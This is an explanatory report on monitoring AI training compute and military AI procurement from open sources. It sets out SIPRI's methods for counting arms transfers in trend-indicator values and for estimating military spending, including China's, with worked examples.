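# Open Monitoring of AI Training Compute and Military AI Procurement

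## What is open monitoring, and what would it measure in AI?

Open monitoring is the regular collection and publication of estimates about an activity by people who have no right of access to it. They work from open sources, meaning published material available to anyone, such as newspapers, company reports, government budgets, building permits and commercial satellite images. The best-known practitioner in military affairs is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose public databases cover arms transfers since 1950 and military spending since 1949. Scholars, journalists and governments use SIPRI's figures even though it has no power to enter a depot or demand an invoice.

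Similar monitoring is now possible for artificial intelligence. Companies train the most capable AI systems in very large data centres, and armed forces buy AI from those companies and others. Neither group publishes a full account, but outsiders can use evidence from buildings, chips, electricity and public contracts to estimate how much computing power AI developers have and some of what armed forces buy.

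### Monitoring, intelligence and verification

Open monitoring means tracking activity, such as arms deliveries, through public sources. For example, a SIPRI researcher might read in a trade journal that a batch of fighter aircraft has reached its buyer, compare the story with the exporting government's annual report, and enter the delivery in SIPRI's database. Under SIPRI's *Sources and methods* for arms transfers, every source must be open to the general public, so a sceptical reader can look for the same evidence.

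States also gather intelligence, with instruments and secrecy that a research institute lacks. The United States and Russia watch each other's forces from outside the other's territory, using photoreconnaissance satellites, radar and electronic surveillance. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, both would do this without any treaty because the systems supply basic military intelligence. Much of what they collect concerns weapons that no treaty limits.

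Verification needs the consent of the parties to an agreement, who give one another or an inspectorate access to establish, to a standard they accept, whether a declaration is true or whether someone has broken a rule. Under nuclear safeguards, the standard example, states declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and its inspectors check that the material stays in peaceful use. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals.

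Verification stops when inspectors lose access, whatever else they have. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had not entered the Iranian nuclear sites attacked in June 2025 for almost a year, and that it no longer had continuous knowledge of the material declared there. The UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement to the same board, says the agency therefore could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material it had been unable to check, including 440 kg of high-enriched uranium. The IAEA bought more than 2,800 satellite images from commercial suppliers in 2025, but such images cannot show how much uranium lies under a damaged roof.

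The sources overlap, since inspectors buy the same pictures as newspapers and intelligence services read the newspapers. The differences are in who has access, who sees the result, and whether there is an agreed rule to judge it against.

Arms control specialists often use "monitoring" in a narrower sense. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations research institute UNIDIR and the London research centre VERTIC, defines monitoring as the means of obtaining information for verification, and verification as the judgement about whether parties comply with an agreement. The wider sense suits AI better, since there is not yet a treaty on computing power to verify. The handbook's assessment of non-governmental monitors applies to both senses. They can publish at once, free of diplomatic constraint, but they depend almost entirely on open sources, so their findings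 may be wrong or incomplete.

### Weapons, budgets and contracts

An arms transfer is the supply of weapons from one state, armed group or international organisation to another by sale, gift, loan or production licence. The finished weapon need not cross a border. In 2025 Australia received two K-9 self-propelled guns made in Australia, and SIPRI counted them because they were made under licence from a South Korean company. SIPRI leaves out small arms and technology transfers, and the second omission matters more as weapons come to depend on software. It measures the rest in its own unit, the trend-indicator value (TIV), which reflects production cost and capability, not the price paid.

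Military expenditure is all state spending on armed forces and military activity, including personnel, operations, procurement, research and bases. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* for military expenditure treats the total as a measure of input, which shows the scale of the resources armed forces use but does not directly measure what those forces can do. The scheme has no separate category for AI. A drone navigation program might count as research while engineers develop it, procurement when the army buys it, and operations once the army pays a yearly fee for it.

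Finding the AI requires looking at individual purchases. Procurement is the buying of goods and services by a government, and the Open Contracting Partnership's *How does the OCDS work?* sets out its stages for publishers of contract data. In a tender, the government describes what it wants and invites offers. It then makes an award to the supplier it has chosen, the two sides sign a contract, and implementation follows, with its payments, amendments and extensions. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Awards and contracts* treats the award and the contract separately because a signed contract can differ from the award in value or length, and some awards never lead to a contract.

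Researchers also have to choose which contract amount to record. The ceiling is the most a contract could be worth, while the obligation is the money the government has legally committed so far, which it pays later. In June 2025 the US Defense Department gave OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a contract to develop prototypes for administrative and combat uses. OpenAI announced a ceiling of $200 million, but the department's notice, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported, put the obligation at the time of award at just under $2 million. Using the ceiling would have overstated the government's commitment on that day about a hundredfold. Researchers who record the obligation instead need to update it if the department commits more money later.

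### Models, chips and data centres

In discussions of computing power, an AI model is a very large set of numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, the developer feeds the model large quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. Running the trained model is called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes training as the part of development that takes the most computing. Running a model once takes very little by comparison, but a popular model runs in many copies for as long as people use it.

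The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model, while chip speed is a rate, in FLOP per second. Confusing the two is the most common mistake in reading these figures. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for 10⁷ seconds (about four months) performs 10²² operations. Ten thousand such chips perform 10²⁶, a one followed by 26 zeros. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data and fall short of their rated speed, by an amount that outsiders seldom know exactly.

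AI chips are the high-end processors that companies install in data centres for this work. They differ in speed, so a simple count can mislead. Analysts often convert the count into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. The H100 is made by the American firm Nvidia. A data centre is the building that houses the chips, together with its power supply and cooling. Its IT power is the electricity that the computers draw. The whole site draws more, and sources do not always specify which of the two a published figure in megawatts measures.

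### Why count compute

Sastry and colleagues list three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Only compute is physical. A large training run may need thousands of specialised chips in one place and a lot of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. The chips also come from a narrow supply chain, with a single manufacturer, TSMC, producing roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. A chip can only be in one place at a time, but anyone who holds a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it and send the copy abroad without customs paperwork or any change visible from outside.

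Sastry and colleagues also call compute quantifiable, meaning that people can easily measure, report and verify it. That is true for the owner of the chips, or for an inspector allowed on site. An outsider mostly has to infer the quantity from indirect evidence, such as a power connection or a sales report, and each inference adds error.

Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they were used for or how capable the resulting models were. The same chips can often both train and run models, for a bank or for an air force. As algorithms improve, a given amount of computing also produces a better model. Training compute therefore measures what went into a model, roughly as military spending measures what went into an army. The properties that people worry about most are harder to measure, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that many of them are difficult even for the developer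 to verify.

Monitoring compute could also miss some specialised military systems because they need little computing. Sastry and colleagues name specialised military AI as a small-scale use that could pose major risks and that compute governance would probably not catch. For example, a program that helps a drone recognise vehicles might train on a cluster too small to attract a satellite analyst's attention. If the program left a public trace, it would most likely be in a budget line or a contract, which is why open monitoring should cover procurement records as well as chips.

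### What an estimate has to state

A hypothetical country has three AI data centres. The first belongs to a company that publishes its inventory of 40,000 chips. The owner of the second publishes nothing, but a building permit lists the site's IT power as 60 megawatts. If each chip, including its share of the server, draws 1 kilowatt, the site holds 60,000 chips; at 1.5 kilowatts, it holds 40,000. The third belongs to the army, and nobody outside knows what it contains. If a newspaper added the published count to the higher estimate and reported that the country "has 100,000 AI chips", readers could not tell from the number that it was partly an estimate and excluded the army's site.

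The first data centre has 40,000 chips, but half are an older type that works at half the speed of the new one, so the site has only 30,000 new-chip equivalents. If the second data centre has only new chips, the two together have between 70,000 and 90,000 new-chip equivalents. This span is the error range. It follows from two guesses about power draw and has no probability attached, unlike a confidence interval, for which the analyst would state, say, a 90 per cent chance that the true value lies inside it.

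The range covers only the two civilian sites, and a coverage statement must make that clear. Widening the range for the second data centre does not account for the missing third site. If the army later discloses 50,000 previously undisclosed chips, the national figure will jump without any new purchases, unless the analyst also corrects the earlier years.

The figure is still useful as a lower bound when sites are missing. Overlooked chips can only raise the total, so the analyst can claim "at least 70,000" without disclosure from the army, but not "at most 90,000".

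### Who would use the figures

Readers already use SIPRI's arms data for quite different purposes. Their questions, according to SIPRI, include how states apply their export control rules and where weapons build-ups could destabilise a region. Wezeman (2015), in slides on the database, says its main goal is to encourage and inform debate about arms exports and acquisitions. Contract data was first designed for other readers. The Open Contracting Partnership's *The Open Contracting Data Standard* names four needs: value for money, fair competition, public integrity and better services. Nobody designed such records to show what an army's software can do, and a researcher who uses them for that will find fields missing.

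For AI, the likely users and their questions are these:

| User | What they would want to know | What the data would need |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Has this developer trained a model large enough for extra legal duties to apply? | A figure for one model, precise near the legal threshold |
| Legislators | How much has the defence ministry committed to AI, with which suppliers, for what? | Obligations as well as ceilings, across all agencies |
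| Treaty negotiators | How much computing capacity does the other side have, and would a breach show in time to respond? | National totals with a credible upper limit, hidden sites included |
| Researchers | How fast is capacity growing, and who holds it? | The same definitions year after year |
| The public and journalists | Who is building the data centre nearby, and which companies supply the army? | Named sites and firms, with sources a reader can check |

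Consistent errors matter least to researchers tracking growth. If an analyst misses a fifth of all chips every year, the estimated total is too low but the growth rate is correct. A regulator needs an accurate total, because a model is either above or below a legal compute threshold. If the estimate's range includes the threshold, it can justify asking the developer a question but little more.

Treaty negotiators need the most information. UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because a single forbidden item proves a violation. This helped persuade the negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles to ban all of them. AI chips are dual-use, meaning that civilian institutions such as hospitals and banks rely on them as well as armies, so a complete ban is hard to imagine. An agreement would more likely limit their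 number or use. Checking a limit on numbers requires knowing the total, including the chips in armies' data centres.

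## How does SIPRI count arms transfers?

For each deal in the SIPRI Arms Transfers Database, SIPRI's researchers record who supplied which weapons to whom, how many and when. To produce a total for a country or a year, they multiply the number of weapons of each type delivered by a fixed trend-indicator value (TIV) for that type, then add up the results.

### From press report to database entry

SIPRI includes a deal only when its researchers have verified, from reliable information, that the customer has placed an order or that deliveries have begun. In May 2021 Croatia confirmed that it would replace its MiG-21 fighters with 12 second-hand Rafale combat aircraft from the French air force, but the deal did not yet qualify because Croatia had not placed the order. It did so in November 2021 with a contract worth €1.1 billion, according to Shephard Media's *Croatia receives first batch of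 French Rafale fighter jets*. Miličić (2025), writing on the website of Croatia's public broadcaster, dates the purchase to 2022 and puts it at €999 million.

The year of delivery is also unclear. Jennings (2024), writing for the defence publisher Janes, reported that France handed over the first six aircraft at a French air base in 2023 but that Croatia received them at its own base near Zagreb in April 2024, so either year could be defended as the delivery year. The news site Militarnyi reported in *France Delivers Nearly All Ordered Rafale Fighter Jets to Croatia* (2025) that the eleventh aircraft had arrived by 21 March 2025, and the Croatian Ministry of Defence reported in *Final Rafale delivered* (2025) that the last landed on 25 April.

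SIPRI's table of deals, the Transfer Register, has seven fields besides the names of supplier and recipient. These sources would fill them as follows:

| Field | Croatian deal, from published sources |
|---|---|
| Number ordered | 12 |
| Weapon designation | Rafale |
| Weapon description | Fighter/ground-attack aircraft |
| Year of order or licence | 2021 (one source has 2022) |
| Years of deliveries | 2023 or 2024, to 2025 |
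| Number delivered | 12 |
| Comments | Second-hand; €999 million or €1.1 billion |

SIPRI's researchers put a figure in brackets when they are unsure of the year of order, the years of delivery or the number delivered. The brackets don't indicate a range, so "(40)" could stand for 38 to 42 or for 20 to 60.

Fighter aircraft are among the easier weapons to track because they are few, expensive and often photographed. Missiles and light armoured vehicles are harder to track. *How Big Is the International Arms Trade?* (Perlo Freeman, 2018) explains that the seller may not disclose the size of an order for these weapons, and that SIPRI's researchers often have to guess how fast the supplier is filling it. The researchers rely most often on specialist periodicals, newspapers and government publications, but their evidence can also include photographs of military parades on enthusiasts' blogs.

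When nobody can establish where a weapon came from, SIPRI records the supplier as "unknown". *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Sudan's civil war, the Rapid Support Forces, which are fighting the army, received four pieces of artillery and at least one air defence system from unknown suppliers in 2021–25. The army also received a combat aircraft from an unknown supplier. These weapons still count towards the recipient's imports and the world total. If several states build a weapon together, SIPRI attributes the delivery to the state where final assembly took place.

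SIPRI leaves out deals that its researchers cannot verify, which lowers the totals for secretive buyers. Algeria's recorded imports fell by 78 per cent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, but George and colleagues mention several unverified reports of Algerian deals with Russia and warn that their estimate may be too low. This bias is deliberate, and *Sources and methods for arms transfers data*, an appendix to SIPRI's 2007 yearbook, describes the estimates as conservative and quite possibly too low. According to the appendix, SIPRI records the sources and calculations behind each entry but does not publish them, so readers cannot check which press reports it relied on.

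### How SIPRI builds the TIV

Counting items would make twelve missiles equal to twelve fighters, so SIPRI needs a common unit, like the H100-equivalent for AI chips.

SIPRI starts from a core set of weapons whose unit production cost is public. Perlo Freeman notes that most are American because the United States publishes such costs. SIPRI converts the costs into constant 1990 prices and assumes that they roughly track military usefulness. In SIPRI's example, a $10 million combat aircraft counts as twice the resource of a $5 million one, and a $100 million submarine counts as ten of the $10 million aircraft.

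For any other weapon, a researcher finds the core weapon that most closely fits its description and compares the two, first on weight, speed, range and payload, then on electronics, engine, armament and materials. The core weapon has to come from the same period, because a 1960s fighter would be a poor guide to the value of a modern one.

Condition matters too. SIPRI gives a weapon that has served in another armed force 40 per cent of the value of a new one. If the supplier has significantly refurbished or modified it before delivery, the figure is 66 per cent. The calculation is therefore:

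TIV of a delivery = number delivered × value of one new item × condition factor (1, 0.66 or 0.40)

The table applies it to three deliveries that SIPRI used as examples for 2021, and to a 2011 example in *Measuring International Arms Transfers*, a SIPRI fact sheet (Holtom, Bromley and Simmel, 2012), that involves refurbished equipment.

| Delivery | One new item (million TIV) | Factor | Number | Total (million TIV) |
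|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Rafale fighters, France to Qatar | 55 | 1 | 6 | 330 |
| Used Centauro fire-support vehicles, Italy to Jordan | 2.25 | 0.40 | 50 | 45 |
| New D-30 aircraft engines, Russia to China | 3 | 1 | 200 | 600 |
| Refurbished Leopard 2A4 tanks, Germany to Singapore | 4 | 0.66 | 59 | 155.76 |

Each Centauro counts as 0.9 million after the 40 per cent rule. The engines add up to nearly twice the value of Qatar's six fighters, but a database of complete weapons would have shown no transfer, because China designed and built the aircraft they went into.

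SIPRI values a used Rafale at 22 million TIV. It counts four of Croatia's 12 used Rafales as delivered in 2025, for a total of 88 million, and all 12 would come to 264 million. If SIPRI had judged that France significantly refurbished the aircraft before delivery, the 12 would come to about 436 million, or 65 per cent more. SIPRI concedes that the differences between one used weapon and another may be huge.

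Perlo Freeman, who used to run SIPRI's work on military spending, also objects that SIPRI publishes no full list of TIVs, although users can work most of them out from the downloadable data. SIPRI does not disclose its criteria for comparing a weapon with a core weapon. One member of the team decides the values, and as of 2018 nobody inside or outside SIPRI had reviewed them since the early 2000s. One result, he reports, is that Russia's Su-30MK has the same TIV as the American F-35, a newer stealth aircraft. He still considers the TIV the best available measure of the volume of arms transfers.

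How much a wrong value matters depends on what the data is used for. If SIPRI values the Su-30MK too highly, it overstates Russia's share of world exports in every period when Russia sold many of these aircraft. Its estimate of how Russia's exports changed over time would still be roughly right if the mix of weapons Russia sold stayed similar.

### What the figures can show, and the 2026 results

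SIPRI recommends using TIVs to measure trends over time, each supplier's or recipient's share of the world total, and the share of a state's transfers that goes to or comes from a particular partner. TIVs measure the resources transferred, not how well the recipient can use them. An F-16 has the same TIV whether the air force receiving it is well trained or can barely keep it flying.

SIPRI applies each change in method to the whole series back to 1950, so that trends are measured by the same rules in every year. Figures from different editions are therefore not comparable. The release of 9 March 2026 replaced all of SIPRI's earlier transfer data.

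SIPRI also compares five-year periods rather than single years in its main results, because a few large deliveries can dominate a single year. Holtom and colleagues report that German exports fell from 2.5 billion TIV in 2010 to 1.2 billion in 2011, but the drop may only reflect when ships and tanks were delivered.

On that basis, the volume of transfers in 2021–25 was 9.2 per cent higher than in 2016–20 and the highest since the end of the cold war, according to SIPRI's yearbook summary (2026). SIPRI identified 66 supplier states, but the largest 25 accounted for 98 per cent of exports and the top five for 70 per cent.

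| Supplier | Share of exports, 2016–20 (%) | Share of exports, 2021–25 (%) | Change in volume (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36 | 42 | +27 |
| France | 8.8 | 9.8 | +21 |
| Russia | 21 | 6.8 | −64 |
| Germany | 5.4 | 5.7 | +15 |
| China | 5.5 | 5.6 | +11 |

Russia's share is lower than in any earlier five-year period since 1950, including the Soviet era. George and colleagues attribute the fall largely to lower deliveries to Algeria, China and Egypt. SIPRI may be underestimating Algeria's imports, so missing data could account for some of the decline, though hardly enough to change the overall trend.

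Ukraine became the largest recipient, with 9.7 per cent of world imports, up from 0.1 per cent. India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Pakistan followed. European states' imports more than trebled, which made Europe the largest importing region for the first time since the 1960s. China's imports fell by 72 per cent as it built more of its own weapons.

In 2025 at least 25 states agreed to buy American weapons and pass them on to Ukraine. SIPRI counts these weapons as exports from the United States to Ukraine, so its totals for Ukraine do not show who paid. The totals are also less certain than usual because the US government became notably more secretive about its deliveries to Ukraine that year.

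### Why a TIV is not a dollar

Many people misread TIVs as money. *Arms exports (SIPRI trend indicator values)*, a page on the statistics website IndexMundi, labels them as millions of US dollars at constant 1990 prices. In a graphic for the US broadcaster PRI, Kuek Ser described the TIV as a measure of "export value" in the same dollars. The error is large. World transfers in 2017 came to about 31 billion TIV, while SIPRI put the financial value of the trade in 2020 at $112 billion or more.

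SIPRI replies that the TIV has never been a price and that nobody should compare it with GDP, military spending, sales or export licences. Holtom and colleagues blame the confusion partly on coincidence. For 2011, SIPRI put German exports at 1.2 billion TIV, the US Congressional Research Service at $1.6 billion and the German government at $1.65 billion. The three figures cover different sets of goods and only two are in money, but they are close enough to look like estimates of the same thing. SIPRI is right, though it has made the mistake easy by building its unit from dollar costs in 1990 prices.

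The price of a deal can differ widely from its TIV. Croatia's 12 Rafales come to 264 million TIV, and Shephard Media puts their cost at about $1.2 billion. Chile agreed to buy 146 used Marder infantry fighting vehicles from Germany for a reported $9.5 million, and SIPRI values them at 0.7 million TIV each, or about 102 million in total. The price per unit of TIV was therefore roughly $4.50 for Croatia and about nine cents for Chile.

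Part of the gap comes from what a contract includes. Croatia's price also covered a flight simulator, a basic weapons package, spare parts, training and three years of support, according to Shephard Media. In an American deal for 345 helicopters built under a German licence, 20 years of support accounted for $2 billion of the $3 billion price. SIPRI cites this bundling as one reason it cannot simply add up prices. Many deals also have no reliable published price, and even when one exists, loan terms and discounts often remain secret. The problem is worse for military aid, since a gift of tanks may appear in financial statistics as zero.

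### Official figures in money

Anyone who wants to know what arms exports contribute to an economy needs their financial value, and has to rely on figures from governments and industry bodies. These figures are hard to add up because there is no internationally agreed definition of "arms", as SIPRI's *Financial value of the global arms trade* explains, and because governments report different stages of a sale. Some publish the value of deliveries, others of signed orders, and others of export licences, which permit a sale that may never take place.

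In 2011, for example, Germany granted individual licences worth €5.4 billion but reported deliveries of only €1.3 billion, because its delivery figure leaves out military equipment other than "war weapons".

SIPRI nonetheless makes a rough estimate of the total financial value of the world's arms transfers, which it put at $138 billion or more for 2022. It uses the value of a country's deliveries in 2022 if the government publishes it, and otherwise the value for 2021. If neither is available, it uses the full value of orders in 2021. If that is also missing, it uses half the value of licences in 2022, because states that publish both deliveries and licences have tended to deliver less than they license. SIPRI uses the licence-based estimate for Germany even though Germany publishes its deliveries. It doubles Canada's figure, which excludes sales to the United States. China publishes no total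 for deliveries, orders or licences.

The result gives a usable order of magnitude but is a poor basis for a growth rate, because SIPRI finds that countries do not always report consistently from year to year. The rise from $112 billion in 2020 to $138 billion in 2022 could partly reflect changes in who reported what.

US figures vary even more. Two parts of the US government estimated the world arms trade in 2014 at $54.1 billion and $188 billion, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Just how big is the international arms trade?* The Congressional Research Service, which produced the lower estimate, counted American government-to-government sales but left out sales that US companies make directly to foreign buyers. The State Department included direct sales, but its method also counted shipments to American forces overseas.

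Recent headlines have the same problem. State Department figures in Defense Daily's *U.S. International Defense Sales Rose 4 Percent In Fiscal 2025* put American defence sales at $331.2 billion in fiscal year 2025, more than twice SIPRI's minimum for the entire world in 2022. However, $226.8 billion of that was the authorised value of direct commercial sales, which measures permission to sell. Sales between governments fell by about 11.5 per cent, according to Defense Archives' *United States arms sales experience continued growth in Fiscal Year 2025*.

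Customs records cover nearly all other trade, but they identify only part of the arms trade. They have categories for arms and ammunition and for tanks and other armoured vehicles, in which the United States exported $5.4 billion and $1.7 billion respectively in 2016. Perlo Freeman explains that customs codes group military aircraft, warships and electronics, which make up much of the arms trade, with their civilian equivalents.

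### What the database leaves out

SIPRI covers only what it calls major weapons, because public information is too thin to track everything else. The main limits in its current rules are these:

| Category | What SIPRI counts |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | Aircraft and helicopters from 500 kg loaded weight; drones from 150 kg |
| Missiles | Guided missiles, torpedoes and shells; guided bombs from 50 kg; one-way attack drones |
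| Armoured vehicles | All with integral armour, unless it is very light |
| Artillery | Calibres of 100 mm and above |
| Air defence | Land-based surface-to-air missile systems; larger anti-aircraft guns |
| Ships | Most ships from 100 tonnes; smaller ones if fast or heavily armed |
| Sensors | Surveillance systems with a range of at least 25 km; most fire-control radars; some sonars |
| Satellites | Reconnaissance satellites |
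| Major components | Certain engines, turrets, naval weapons and air refuelling systems |

SIPRI excludes small arms, trucks, ammunition, lighter artillery, most components, technology transfers, and repair and support services, but it counts portable guided missiles. It lists a qualifying component, such as a radar or an engine, separately only if it comes from a different supplier than the vehicle, ship or aircraft carrying it.

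SIPRI's rules for what to count change over time. The version with the 2021 examples counted drones from 20 kg, but the threshold is now 150 kg. A 100 kg surveillance drone therefore no longer qualifies, while a one-way attack drone of the same weight counts as a missile. The earlier rules also included weapons delivered without proper government authorisation, which SIPRI now excludes. Anyone studying small drones or illicit supply needs to check which version of the rules produced the figures.

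Leaving out services changes how suppliers rank by monetary value. The British group Campaign Against Arms Trade argues in *US arms exports* that SIPRI's data probably understate American dominance because services make up a significant part of the value of US contracts.

SIPRI's count similarly misses software upgrades. Suppose an air force buys 20 large drones and, three years later, a program that lets them recognise vehicles without an operator. SIPRI would record the drones at delivery but not the program, even if it cost more than the drones and changed what they could do. SIPRI would count a new radar from another country, but not better software for the old one.

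The timing of modifications can also affect the value. SIPRI values used weapons at 66 per cent of new ones if the supplier significantly modifies them before delivery, but at 40 per cent if the buyer takes them as they are and pays for the same work later. With later modification, the 59 tanks that went to Singapore would have counted as about 94 million TIV instead of 156 million.

SIPRI has widened its coverage before, adding radars in the 1980s and gun turrets in 2006. It justified adding the turrets partly by explaining that open sources allow researchers to identify them as separate items. Few pieces of software can be identified this way. SIPRI points out in a paper on export controls that AI algorithms, training data and models almost always cross borders as intangible transfers, which are much less visible to national authorities than shipments of goods. A public register of military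 AI would therefore have to record contracts and licences as well as deliveries.

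## How is military spending estimated when governments publish only part of it?

SIPRI takes most countries' military spending from their governments' own accounts. China's official defence budget leaves out some military costs, so SIPRI adds estimates for them and arrives at a total about 1.4 times the official one. Some of these additions come from other published Chinese budgets. SIPRI calls the largest addition, for research, "educated guesswork".

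### What counts as military spending

SIPRI counts spending on the armed forces, the defence ministry, other agencies working on defence projects, military space activities, and any paramilitary force it judges to be trained and equipped for military operations. It leaves out civil defence and the costs of past military activity, such as veterans' benefits, demobilisation and the destruction of old weapons.

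Whether a payment counts as military spending can depend on a fine distinction. Tian and Su (2021) explain in *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* that SIPRI includes ordinary retirement pensions because a state could not maintain an armed force without them, but excludes compensation for war injuries as a cost left over from earlier fighting.

Military aid counts as spending by the donor. US military expenditure fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, and SIPRI (2026) attributes the fall mainly to a sharp reduction in military aid to other countries. The fall therefore does not mainly reflect a cut in spending on US forces.

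Few governments publish enough detail for SIPRI to apply its definition of military spending in full, so SIPRI treats the definition as a guideline and often has to use national figures unchanged. It prioritizes keeping each country's coverage the same from year to year, even if two countries' figures then cover different things. The data are therefore better for following one country over time than for comparing two countries closely.

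Definitions cause disputes even among fairly open governments. NATO's figure for Canada in 2025 is $5.0 billion higher than SIPRI's $37.5 billion, and SIPRI cannot check the difference because NATO does not disclose what the extra spending covers. NATO members also have a spending target, which gives them a reason to count spending broadly. In 2025, Italy reportedly tried to include the cost of a bridge to Sicily.

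### Choosing and joining sources

SIPRI prefers official data, which includes budgets, defence white papers, public finance statistics and governments' answers to questionnaires. Its second choice is publications that quote official data, such as the statistics of NATO and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Specialist journals and newspapers rank last, although the arms transfers database relies heavily on them. SIPRI also pays outside experts on particular countries, typically $150–500 a year, to supply data.

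SIPRI generally accepts official figures until it has convincing information that they are wrong. Its figures for the most recent years are usually based on budgets rather than actual spending, and it often revises them later.

When no single source covers the whole period, SIPRI links two sources that overlap. It keeps the spending levels from the better source and extends them backwards or forwards using the yearly percentage changes from the other. It relied on this method especially when it rebuilt its figures for the years before 1988.

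Suppose a finance ministry has published figures that include military pensions, but only since 2020, while an older IMF series leaves pensions out:

| Year | Finance ministry, with pensions | IMF, without pensions | Linked series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 100 | 133 |
| 2019 | – | 120 | 160 |
| 2020 | 200 | 150 | 200 |
| 2021 | 210 | – | 210 |

The IMF series rises by 25 per cent from 2019 to 2020, so the linked figure for 2019 is 200 ÷ 1.25, or 160. It rises by 20 per cent from 2018 to 2019, so the linked figure for 2018 is 160 ÷ 1.20, or 133. Joining the two sources without this adjustment would show spending jumping from 120 to 200 in one year, mostly because of the pensions.

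Linking assumes that the missing part grew as fast as the rest. If pensions in this country were 50 every year, true spending was 150 in 2018 and rose by one third by 2020, but the linked series shows a rise of one half.

### What SIPRI adds for China

China publishes a yearly total for national defence, with little detail. In 1999 the political scientist Shaoguang Wang identified seven kinds of military spending that the total appeared to omit, and SIPRI used his method, with updates, for two decades. Tian and Su then went back through the Chinese budget documents and revised it. Their figures for 2019, in billions of yuan, were:

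| Item | Old estimate | New estimate | Basis of the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official defence budget | 1,213 | 1,213 | Published |
| Research and development outside the budget | 173.9 | 172.6 | Inferred from civilian agencies' reports |
| Demobilisation and retirement payments | 112.1 | 139.9 | Published in other budgets |
| People's Armed Police | 224.6 | 123.6 | Published in other budgets |
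| Coast guard | – | 11.1 | Half of an estimated budget |
| Military construction | 69.4 | 0.1 | Published in other budgets |
| Arms imports | 10.0 | 0.5 | Estimate, phased out by 2020 |
| **Total** | **1,803** | **1,660** | |

Wang's list also included subsidies to arms companies and the army's commercial earnings, which SIPRI now sets at zero. SIPRI's new total for 2019 is 1.37 times the official budget, down from 1.49 in the old estimate. About three-fifths of what SIPRI adds to the official budget comes from figures that the Chinese government publishes elsewhere. SIPRI also lists the finance ministry documents behind its 2021 figure, so readers can check more than they can with the arms transfers database.

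The People's Armed Police is a paramilitary force that keeps order at home and supports the army in wartime. Until a reform that began in 2017, it also fought fires and guarded gold mines and forests, and SIPRI's old method counted the whole force. Spending on the force then fell by 40 per cent because the non-military units moved elsewhere, but the old figure for 2019 was a projection that assumed the force's budget had grown in step with the defence budget.

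The estimate for construction spending went wrong in a similar way. Wang had assumed that 5 per cent of state construction spending was military, based on data for 1949–79. After China stopped publishing the relevant series in 2006, SIPRI raised its estimate each year in line with economic growth, and by 2019 it had reached 69.4 billion yuan. Tian and Su then found a budget document that put the figure at 96 million yuan, roughly 700 times less. They suspect this is too low, since it may not cover building on disputed islands in the South China Sea, but they think the true figure is at most a few billion yuan.

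Almost every Western publication that placed arms imports outside the defence budget either cited Wang or took this for granted, and Tian and Su found no convincing evidence for it in Wang's sources.

The new estimate has weak points too. SIPRI's definition excludes demobilisation, but its figure for China includes 35.5 billion yuan for resettling demobilised officers. Tian and Su assumed that half of the coast guard's 2015 budget was military, then raised the figure as the number of ships grew. They give the growth rate as 16 per cent a year, but their published figures rise by closer to 19 per cent. This discrepancy has little effect on the estimate because the coast guard makes up only 0.7 per cent of the total.

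The estimate leaves out spending that the researchers could not divide into military and civilian parts. It therefore omits military research paid for by local governments, which they put at perhaps 3.5 billion yuan.

### Inferring the hidden research

The Chinese government says that its defence budget covers military research. Tian and Su cite evidence that other agencies fund additional military research, but no document gives the amount. SIPRI estimates it by subtracting the spending that civilian agencies account for in their annual reports from the central government's total spending on science and technology. The remainder should belong to agencies that do not report, most of which have military or security functions. SIPRI assumes that 90 per cent of this remainder is military.

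Yerger, Hodgins and Ma (2024), in *Estimating Foreign Military Investment*, a report from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, repeated the subtraction with data for 2021:

- The central government spent 379 billion yuan on science and technology.
- Agencies that disclosed their science spending accounted for 248 billion.
- The remaining 131 billion went to agencies that did not disclose theirs.
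- At 90 per cent, military research came to 118 billion.

SIPRI's figure for 2019, two years earlier, was 172.6 billion. The gap arises because SIPRI does not repeat the subtraction every year. It calculated the undisclosed part from reports for 2011–14 and has since raised that figure in line with total science spending. Yerger and colleagues infer that the undisclosed part has grown more slowly than the total. Tian and Su had considered a yearly subtraction but kept the existing method, partly for consistency over time.

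Neither calculation tests the 90 per cent figure. Yerger and colleagues list the defence ministry, the Ministry of State Security, the cryptography administration, the space administration and the National Nuclear Safety Administration among the non-disclosing agencies. Some of these surely do civilian work, but outsiders cannot tell how much. Including the defence ministry may also lead to double counting, because the official defence budget already pays for research at the army's own institutes.

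### Which assumptions carry the result

Changing the 90 per cent while leaving everything else in SIPRI's 2019 estimate alone gives these totals:

| Share of undisclosed research assumed to be military | Total (billion yuan) | Multiple of official budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,488 | 1.23 |
| 50 per cent | 1,584 | 1.31 |
| 90 per cent (SIPRI) | 1,660 | 1.37 |
| All | 1,680 | 1.38 |

The claim that China spends 1.4 times its official budget depends on the research item, but the broader claim that it spends well over that budget does not. The research item may be too high. In an older commentary, SIPRI conceded that its research estimate was "rather large" and would give China one of the world's highest ratios of research to procurement.

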